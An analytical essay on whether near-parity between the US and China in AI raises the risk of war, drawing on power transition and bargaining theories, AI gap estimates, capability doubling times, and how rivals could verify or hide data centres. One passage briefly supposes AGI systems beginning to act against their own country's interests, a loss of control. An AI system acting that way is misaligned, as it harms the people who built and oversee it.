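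Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from a larger set of cases. It covers 94 wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. Rising and dominant powers fought each other only twice, when England joined France's war against Spain in 1648 and when China fought the United States in Korea in 1950. Rising powers usually attacked weak or declining states, which were easier to beat and still brought prestige.

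Allison counts twelve wars and Lebow counts two, and much of the gap comes from their definitions. On Lebow's list of powers, no state was dominant between 1815 and 1917, so no war in that period could count as one between a rising power and a dominant one. Lebow treats Germany as an established great power from 1871 and Japan as one from 1905, so the world wars do not count either, although Allison includes both. Lebow also stops classing China as a rising power in 1990, so a war between China and the United States now would not add to his total.

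### What the attackers wanted

Lebow also examined why states started these wars. Some wars had more than one motive, so he counted 107 motives for the 94 wars. Standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, accounts for 62 of the motives, or 58%. Security accounts for only 19. The rest are revenge (11), material gain (8) and various others (7).

If this is right, most attackers did not act out of the fear Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists put at the centre of international politics. Lebow thinks the same data count against power transition theory and bargaining theories like Fearon's.

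But Lebow assigned the motives himself, mostly from historians' accounts, to test his own theory. He tried to correct for this by favouring other motives whenever he could. For example, he coded the First World War as a war for both security and standing, though he thought standing came first. He counts 107 states that started wars in one passage and 120 in another. He also accepts that studying only the states that attacked makes security look less important than it was, since the countries they invaded were certainly worried about it. Security became a more common motive over time and played a part in 10 of the 31 wars in the twentieth century.

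A desire for standing can also combine with a change in power to cause war. A state may resent its low rank for fifty years and attack only once it thinks it can win. Organski's dissatisfied challenger, which wants a say in the rules, is at least partly after standing. Lebow's evidence therefore counts more against the idea that fear causes most wars than against the idea that dissatisfied states attack when they become strong enough.

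Lebow's nine largest wars, which drew in most of the great powers, may be more useful for thinking about the United States and China. Almost every state that began one of these wars lost it, and in six of them the attacker had expected to fight a short war against a weaker country. In 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe was fighting. A war over Taiwan could start in the same way. The balance between the two great powers might then matter less than whether China's government expected the United States to stay out.

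### Why the results conflict

Power is hard to measure. Most of the statistical studies use the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country with a fifth of the world total in each would score 0.2.

The index dates from the early 1970s and suits an age of mass armies and heavy industry better than the present. It does not directly measure technology or wealth. China passed the United States on this index around the turn of the century, partly because it makes so much steel (about half of the world's total, compared with less than 5% for the United States). By this measure, the transition has already happened without a war.

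Other measures give different dates. Lebow and Benjamin Valentino multiplied each country's GDP by its population. GDP is already population times output per person, so their measure counts population twice. A country with four times its rival's population then draws level at a sixteenth of the rival's output per person, instead of the quarter it needs on Organski's formula. On this measure, China overtook the United States in the 1980s, when it was still poor. It also makes Russia the strongest power in Europe for most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when most governments thought it was France and later Britain.

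Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio of two states' CINC scores, the usual measure of their relative power, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. This is a serious problem for research on parity, because the theories are about states with similar chances of winning, and two states with equal scores may not have similar chances. Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine learning to the same data to build a new score, which was about ten times better at predicting outcomes. When they used it to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, which had tested an argument like Powell's about mismatched power and benefits, their results contradicted the study's conclusions.

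One problem with national totals is that they leave out how well a country fights. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) describes three wars in which the weaker side won or forced a stalemate: the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. In each, the outcome depended heavily on military doctrine, readiness, geography and how much of its strength the larger power could bring to the fighting.

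Researchers can get opposite answers even with a single index. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of Williams's online textbook, shows this with data on military confrontations from 1816 to 2014. In the first test, each pair of countries appears twice a year, once with each country as the possible attacker. The stronger a country was compared with its rival, the more likely it was to start a confrontation, which seems to support balance-of-power theory. In the second, each pair appears once, and the test measures whether it had a confrontation at all. Unequal pairs had fewer confrontations, which seems to support power transition theory.

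Williams admits not knowing why the results differ, but they may not conflict. Within a pair, the stronger state may be more likely to start trouble, even if very unequal pairs have less trouble overall. Both effects are small. In the first test's estimates, doubling a country's advantage in power raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by only about 6%, while being neighbours, by land or across a limited stretch of sea, multiplies the odds by about 23.

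After comparing many measures of power, Williams also found that they were strongly correlated and that choosing a different one rarely made much difference. This is hard to reconcile with Carroll and Kenkel's results. A plausible explanation is that most pairs of countries are so unequal that any sensible measure ranks them the same way. The measures would then disagree mainly about close pairs, which are the ones that matter for a study of parity.

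### Size and distance

Equality may also look more dangerous than it is because great powers are usually fairly equal to each other but not to small countries. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, compares conflict to gravity, which is stronger between large bodies and weaker between distant ones. Powerful countries have more means of fighting and more reasons to fight, so two large countries are a dangerous pair whatever the balance between them. Researchers who ignore size may therefore mistake the effect of having two large countries for an effect of parity.

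Hegre's subtitle, "Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills", has conflicting implications for American policy. If the United States gained a clear lead by growing faster, the wider power gap between the two countries should reduce the risk of conflict, but the increase in American power should raise it.

*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler, 2017) offers a historical explanation for the link between parity and conflict. New states tend to appear in groups, as in South America in the early nineteenth century and Africa after 1960. States founded at the same time in the same region start out with similar strength, and their relative strength changes little afterwards. They are also neighbours, often with unsettled borders. Much of the link could therefore result from where and when states were founded.

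Gibler's argument is a bigger problem for studies of all states than for studies of great powers. The United States and China are on different continents, and their relative strength has changed greatly since 1980, so a theory about young neighbours with fairly fixed capabilities does not describe them well. But the argument still weakens the statistical results that people might otherwise use to predict how the two countries will behave.

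A single figure for each country's power can also mislead, because a country has less usable power the farther from home it fights. *Power, Parity, and Place* argues that researchers have usually forgotten this decline, known as the loss-of-strength gradient. If country A is twice as strong as country B but can bring only half of its strength to B's coast, the two are equal there. Near A's coast, B is the one weakened by distance, and A's advantage is much more than two to one.

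The military balance between the United States and China may be much closer around Taiwan than in the middle of the Pacific. Two countries could be at parity only in the place where they are likely to fight.

### From past wars to an AI rivalry

None of these studies measured a lead in technology, let alone in AI. If an American company automated all of its research next year, the country's CINC score would hardly change until the results reached its factories or armed forces. More data centres would raise the score by increasing energy consumption, but using the same amount of energy for heating would raise it just as much. The historical results therefore apply to a near-tie in AI only to the extent that AI changes national power.

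The time scale also differs, since *The War Ledger* used stretches of about twenty years and most later studies use annual figures. A lead of eight months could open and close between two entries in such data. Fogg looked for effects of the speed of change, but also used yearly figures. Even if faster change makes war more likely, such data cannot show how governments would react to a shift over a few months. Almost all the great-power wars in the data also took place before nuclear weapons existed.

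The six cases of parity without overtaking are the closest historical match for two countries that stay level throughout a parallel takeoff. None of them led to a major war. But if each case had a one in four chance of war, which is the table's overall rate, all six would still avoid war about 18% of the time.

Distance may matter less in an AI rivalry than in past ones. An army weakens as it moves away from its bases, but a cyberattack on a data centre can start from anywhere. Two countries on opposite sides of an ocean could therefore threaten each other's AI programmes almost as easily as neighbours could. Distant countries would still lack many of the border disputes that have made neighbours fight, although China and the United States do have a territorial dispute over Taiwan.

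If standing has been as important as Lebow believes, near-equal AI could matter to governments as a question of rank even before it has much military value. This need not lead to war. Lebow thinks war no longer wins a country the respect it once did, and he mentions space exploration as another expensive way to seek standing. A country might try to prove its greatness by building the best AI, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with rockets. But Lebow also argues that leaders who feel slighted become angry and careless about risk, and a government might feel slighted if another country tried to keep it permanently in second place.

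Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a useful warning, although Japan was far weaker and so this was not a case of parity. Lebow attributes the attack largely to the American oil embargo, which made Japanese leaders increasingly desperate and convinced many of them that they had to fight while they still could. He adds that Japan had brought the embargo on itself by invading China. American chip controls are much less severe, since China can make some of its own chips and its economy can run without the best ones. The controls would resemble the oil embargo more closely if China's leaders came to believe that a few months without enough chips would decide the country's future.

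## Does a lead in AI become national power?

Power transition theorists and balance-of-power theorists both write about the strength of whole countries. A near-tie between two countries' AI models matters to their arguments only if better AI makes a country richer or better armed. If the United States led China by eight months in AI and gained almost nothing from it, the balance between them would depend on the same things as in 2015, such as economic growth and shipbuilding. China could then match or overtake the United States in AI without a power transition.

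If AI adds to national power slowly, through decades of faster economic growth, the rivalry would resemble the power transitions Organski described, and whichever country made better use of AI would gradually gain on the other. If AI adds to national power within months, Fearon's and Powell's work on expected shifts in power is a better guide, because a government could go from feeling secure to expecting defeat in less than a year.

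### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three months to about eight, partly because testers look at different models and skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public proprietary model to reach the score of the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison of cyberattack skills, which Clark (2026) described in July in *Import AI 465*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes the comparison using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI.

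| Skill tested | Chinese model | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Narrow cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | Clark |
| Cyber skills, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 2026 | Barry |

The British institute had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed. Any single figure also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model replaces it. Ahmed expects the gap to widen because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. All these comparisons use public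 models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A small gap in average scores can hide a large one in a particular skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8% below the best American model on Raschka's index, and China Daily puts the overall gap at only 3%. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers an earlier version, found a much larger gap in hacking skill. British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A military planner would learn more from these results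 than from an average score.

The gap in computing power is much wider. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's capacity in May 2025. Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies hold roughly 70% of the world's computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. American companies also design the most advanced AI chips. China, however, generates about 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, according to the figure Gao gave 凤凰网 this year. The two countries are more evenly matched in talent. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers but that the most talented ones tend to go to the United States.

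In a Foreign Affairs essay published on 20 October, historian Niall Ferguson, Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described the two countries' strengths as mirror images. According to Huxiu's partial Chinese translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has plentiful power and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips. The United States should therefore pull ahead if chips are the main obstacle to AI progress over the next few years, and China should catch up if the main obstacle is electricity.

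Adoption, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI, is harder to compare. SCSP (2025), an American think tank, judged in January 2025 that China was better organised for it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that businesses across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of leading with the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. An American factory that runs a Chinese model still adds to American output, so the country that builds a model may not get most of the benefit.

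### How strong a challenger has to be

To judge how an AI lead would affect the balance of power, it helps to know how large a change would matter. Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, examined this in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). She used the countries that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 to test which common measures of power worked and how high a country had to score to be a great power.

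Many of these great powers were much weaker than the leading state, and some competed hard against it with only a quarter or a third of its GDP. The Soviet Union kept the United States in an expensive rivalry for decades, although its economy never exceeded about 44% of America's. On most of Lind's measures, China today is stronger than the Soviet Union was at its peak, so Lind counts it as a superpower. No country besides China and the United States qualifies as even a great power. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the armed forces required, while India and Russia spend far too little on theirs.

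Lind concludes that whether China will overtake the United States is the wrong benchmark, because a challenger can fight a serious war from far below parity. This counts against the 80% convention and limits what a modest American lead in AI could achieve. At market exchange rates, China's economy is a little under two-thirds the size of America's. If AI let the American economy grow almost four percentage points a year faster than China's, it would still take about ten years for China's economy to fall to 44% of the size of America's, the level at which the Soviet Union was able to sustain the Cold War.

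Lind's thresholds come from a period when power depended on people, factories and weapons. CSET argues that a major technology can change the value of what countries already have. Railways, for example, benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. AI might make data centres as important to national power as steelworks once were. In that case, China's computing power, which is a seventh or a fifth of America's, would matter more than its GDP, and China could be weaker than Lind's measures suggest.

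### Five ways AGI could shift power

CNAS argues that building AGI would not be enough to make a country dominant. The country would also have to use AGI for valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than it could by other means, which might not always be possible. CNAS proposes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects.

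A lead in AI probably adds to national power most broadly through the economy, but even the company that builds a good model may not earn much from it. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out this year. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, though it had doubled every year since 2022. Most of the economic gain from such a model would go to the businesses that use it, after they have reorganised their work.

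Control over information could shift power sooner. If people in a hundred countries ask one country's AI systems about history, law and current events, that country's companies and government can influence what those people believe. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks China gives its models away partly to make other countries dependent on them. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt see a similar risk in relying on either superpower's AI, because a foreign government cannot inspect the model or stop its owner from raising the price or cutting off access.

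How quickly a lead in AI becomes military power depends on the weapon. A cyberattack needs only software and computers, so a better model could be useful to an army within days. A better drone or submarine still has to be manufactured. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder the sources of military power, but thinks the United States and Europe must reverse a severe decline in their defence and industrial sectors to benefit. An AI lead might therefore give the United States an early advantage in cyberattacks, while China, with more shipyards and factories, gained more in conventional weapons.

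The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not immediately stop the military from using the company's AI. Segal reports that American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran even as the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk.

Loss of control differs from the other mechanisms because it could make the leading country weaker. If the United States reached AGI first and its systems began to act against American interests, the country in second place might be better off than the leader. Political effects could also go either way, since AI might improve public services but also eliminate jobs. An AI lead could raise a country's power through growth and weapons but reduce it through accidents and unrest. CNAS expects all five mechanisms to work in complicated ways.

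### Inventing AI and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that technologies many industries can use, such as electricity and computers, add most to national power when they spread through the whole economy, which takes decades. The more familiar explanation of how new technology changes the balance of power is that a country invents something, dominates the new industry for a time and grows rich on the profits. Ding thinks this explanation fits general-purpose technologies poorly, and that people who watch the race for the best model are paying attention to the wrong thing.

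Ding's main evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A hundred years later, Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips persuaded many Americans that Japan would overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not partly because American businesses used computers more widely.

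If Ding is right, China may be weaker in AI than it appears from its models. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China ranked much higher on measures of its ability to innovate than on those of its ability to spread new technology. This conflicts with SCSP's view that China is better organised for adoption, though a government can set national targets well and still struggle to get small companies to change how they work.

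A rough calculation shows why adopting AI quickly could matter more than getting it first. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that using autonomous AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Suppose two equal economies would grow by 2% a year without agents and 5.8% with them. If one country gets the agents eight months before the other, its economy ends up about 2.5% larger. If both get them at the same time but one takes ten years longer to put them to use, the faster adopter's economy ends up 44% larger. On these assumptions, an eight-month lead in models would barely change national power.

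The strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow this pattern is that AI may speed up its own adoption. A factory owner who wanted electric motors in 1900 had to find engineers who understood them, but a company that wants AI agents may be able to use other agents to rewrite its software and train its staff. Hospitals and government departments would still be slow to change their rules, and robots would still have to be built in factories. Even so, adoption might take a few years instead of several decades, and the lead that matters would then be in the AI that makes adoption easier.

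### How a steady lag becomes a growing gap

The calculation with 5.8% growth assumes that AI gives each country a single boost to its growth rate. If AI progress keeps speeding up, a short lead becomes more valuable. Suppose the follower always reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the ratio between them is:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

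If the follower is six months behind and AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. It stays twice as capable as long as the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same lag makes the leader four times as capable, because its capability doubles twice in those six months. If the doubling time falls to one month, its capability doubles six times, which makes it 64 times as capable.

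| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 256 times |

The 3.6-month row comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

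If Chinese models are about three months behind, as Raschka found, they would therefore manage tasks a little over half as long as the best American models can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for open-weight and closed models. Using an older doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, it found that a 4.4-month lag meant a 1.74-fold difference in task length. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a 2.3-fold difference. But Mozilla also found that the task length of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than its 5.5-month figure for closed models, so the lag was shrinking. The simple formula does not account for this.

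AI could shorten the doubling time further by helping with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Reaching a doubling time of one month would still require a large further speedup.

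Task length is also a poor measure of national power. A model that can do a 16-hour programming task is not necessarily worth twice as much to an economy as one that can do an 8-hour task. The longer task may split easily into two shorter ones, but the 16-hour model could be worth far more than double if the job needs slightly more than the 8-hour model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no computer can score. AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Even the effect on research speed is hard to calculate, because researchers also spend time writing instructions, waiting and checking the AI's work, as METR (2026) pointed out in January.

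Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed, and the difference was growing. We should expect some difference because real work is messier than a test. But Naam's figures suggest that a doubling in METR's measure may bring much less than a doubling in useful research, let alone in a country's output or military strength.

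### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Some economists and AI researchers think the leading country could eventually dominate the world through growth alone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers how one country might come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

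One of Davidson's arguments depends on superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. This could happen if AI systems and robots did most of the work, since a larger economy could build more of them, and they would also improve the technology. Suppose two countries' economies start equal, and the leader's doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months and then in six weeks. The follower's does the same a year later. After one year the leader's economy is twice as large as the follower's. After another ten and a half months it is nearly nine times as large, although the follower is still only a year behind.

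No economy has ever grown like that, and the example leaves out what the follower could gain from the leader. If the leading country sells its products abroad and its technology spreads, other countries will grow faster too. Davidson considers both of these, and the possibility that the leading country claims resources in space before others can reach them.

Another RAND report examines when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance. According to a summary by Think Tank Weekly, the report identifies two main routes. The first is an intelligence explosion. In the second, which doesn't require self-improving AI, the leader earns more from its AI, spends the extra income on data centres and factories, and then earns more again. The report also finds that outsiders quickly lose their ability to change the outcome as the gap widens, so export controls or other measures would have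 to come early.

These arguments and Ding's mostly apply to different stages of AI development. Ding's account is convincing while people still have to learn how to use AI and businesses have to reorganise around it. Davidson's becomes more plausible once AI systems can build and run most of an economy by themselves. Current systems write software and do research, but people still do most physical work, so a lead of a few months today is more likely to matter for cyberattacks and AI research than for GDP.

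### What would keep the gap small

Diminishing returns to AI research would make a lead less valuable. If researchers ran short of good ideas and capability doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. There is little sign of this yet. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

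Copying could shorten the lag. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether this will continue. Some writers expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. Copying also has to get faster as progress does, or the copier will fall further behind. If it takes three months to gather a rival's outputs and train a new model on them, the leader will be 1.8 times as capable as the copier at today's doubling time, but eight times as capable if capability doubles every month. The leader could also keep its best models for its own researchers, which would leave rivals with less to copy.

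A breakthrough can even help the country that is behind. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including its own. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that this erased a century of British advantage almost immediately and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain stayed ahead, but only by nearly doubling its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. An American breakthrough that let small, cheap models do the work of large ones might similarly reduce the value of America's huge data centres.

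Physical limits would slow a country's efforts to turn AI into national power, even if AI kept improving. An AI system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but a company would still have to get the materials, build the production line and test the missile. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Niall Ferguson, 2026) argues that without regulation or an arms control agreement, the only constraints on the AI race are physical and financial.

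Money could seriously constrain both countries. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest that a great power can probably afford only two of three things: leadership in technology, military commitments around the world and generous welfare at home. In Huxiu's summary of their figures, the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. China relies on state banks and debt to fund its AI investment. The country that can keep paying for data centres, power stations and factories through a bad decade may gain more power from AI than the one that reaches AGI first.

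## Can rivals tell who is ahead?

Rival governments must each estimate their chance of winning a war, and their estimates may conflict. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that such disagreements start wars. Two countries usually fight when each expects to do well, and they stop once the fighting has shown which is stronger. Blainey therefore thought clear superiority kept the peace better than an even balance, because it left little doubt about who would win. Power transition theorists also think clear superiority is safer, but their argument, unlike Blainey's, depends on who wrote the international rules and who dislikes them.

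On the bargaining account, some disagreement is harmless, because both sides also want to avoid the costs of fighting. Let *x* be one country's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *y* the other country's estimate of its own chance. If they agreed, *x* and *y* would add up to 1. As before, *a* and *b* are the shares of the stake that each would lose by fighting. No peaceful split satisfies both countries if:

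*x* + *y* − 1 > *a* + *b*

If each side would lose 20%, peace becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 140%. If each would lose 5%, the threshold falls to 110%.

### Why governments do not compare notes

Fearon asked why sensible leaders would disagree, since two governments with the same evidence should reach similar estimates. Lasting disagreement suggests that each has private information, meaning knowledge about its own strength or resolve that its rival cannot verify. They could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but neither has much reason to be honest. A weak state can get better terms by looking strong, so its rival discounts whatever it says. A strong state may hide its best weapons and plans so that its rival cannot prepare for them.

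Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Together, the two estimates add up to nearly 150%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region but could not use it to persuade Russia. The Russians would have suspected a bluff, and a convincing account of the Japanese plan would have shown them what to defend.

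A country can reveal some secrets with little harm to itself. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, recalls that German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887, which helped him get his terms. The treaty kept its full value after Russia read it, whereas Japan's plan would have lost most of its value. AI involves both kinds of secret. A country can reveal how many chips it owns without losing any of them. If it reveals a new training method or a flaw in a rival's software, the rival can copy the method or repair the flaw.

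Governments may also create uncertainty on purpose. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori modeled two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Similarly, a poker player who bet only on good cards would win very little, because opponents would learn to fold.

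### Why the same error matters more near parity

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, modeled a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing the least its rival would accept. Reed concluded from the model and from statistical tests that this uncertainty is greatest when the two states are nearly equal in power, which makes conflict more likely.

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 and country B has 95, and each overestimates its own strength by 10%. A compares its estimate of 110 with B's 95, B compares its estimate of 104.5 with A's 100, and both expect to win. If B's strength were only 50, the same 10% error would raise its estimate to 55, and B would still expect to lose.

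The stronger side does not always win, so each country's estimate of its chance of winning is a better guide. Suppose small advantages greatly affect the outcome, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths raised to the fourth power. A country that is 25% stronger then has a 71% chance of winning. The table shows each country's estimate of its own chance if both overrate themselves by 10%.

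| Strength of A to B | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 59% | 59% | 119% |
| 5 to 4 | 78% | 37% | 116% |
| 2 to 1 | 96% | 8% | 104% |
| 4 to 1 | 99.7% | 0.6% | 100.3% |

When the two countries are equally strong, this error rules out a peaceful split if their combined losses from a war would be less than about 19% of the value of the stake. When A is twice as strong, it does so only if those losses would be less than about 4%.

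The result depends on the assumption that small advantages matter a lot. If the odds equalled the ratio of strengths, the two estimates would add up to about 105% at parity and 104% when A was twice as strong, so parity would hardly matter. People who think a lead of months in AI could be decisive are making that assumption, and under it a near-tie leaves the most room for dangerous mistakes.

Reed's argument also applies only to some kinds of uncertainty. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out that Reed modelled uncertainty about who would win, while Fearon modelled uncertainty about how much a war would harm each side. China may not know how many losses the United States would accept over Taiwan, but that is no harder to judge when the two are equally powerful than when one is much stronger. Reed's statistical evidence also calls for some caution, because tests of this kind usually rely on indexes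 of national power such as CINC, which Carroll and Kenkel found to be poor predictors of who wins.

### What a rival can observe

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A published model is the easiest thing to study, because a rival's engineers can rent or download it and test it.

Large data centres are also hard to miss. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only around 500 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could watch that many sites. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres of this size, and warns that even this range is probably too low, partly because Chinese sites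 are missing from the data. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could also generate its own electricity. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s.

According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a training run on 100,000 chips under the sea is technically feasible, but few companies make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables, so other countries could watch for both. An ordinary industrial building would be an easier place to hide one, since trucks and workers come and go there anyway. A state could also spread its training over many small sites, whose electricity use would look from outside much like that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a project.

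A country that found all of its rival's chips would still not know how the rival was using them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives three reasons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. One country may control a data centre in another, the same chips can do many different jobs, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A site's pattern of power use may show whether it is training a model or running one, but not how good the model is.

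### What stays inside the laboratory

The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. Foreign governments have no such access, except through spies. Public models can also give a false idea of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from a single jump. Including the internal models shows that progress has sped up.

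The speed of research is even harder to see. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a private version of the report gave this estimate with less confidence and called a speedup of more than twofold plausible. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

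When METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese intelligence analyst would most want to see that information. METR had kept the right to say how much was missing, and did so in the published version.

Even with full access, METR could only narrow the speedup to a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose Chinese developers still work at the old pace, and their government tries to forecast the gap a year from now. If American developers are 1.3 times as fast, the gap grows by less than four months' worth of progress at the old pace. If they are three times as fast, it grows by two years' worth. The smaller increase would change little, but the larger one might frighten a government into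 taking serious risks.

Western governments have misjudged China too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was in line with existing trends. The paper warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

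### A discovery without its methods

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

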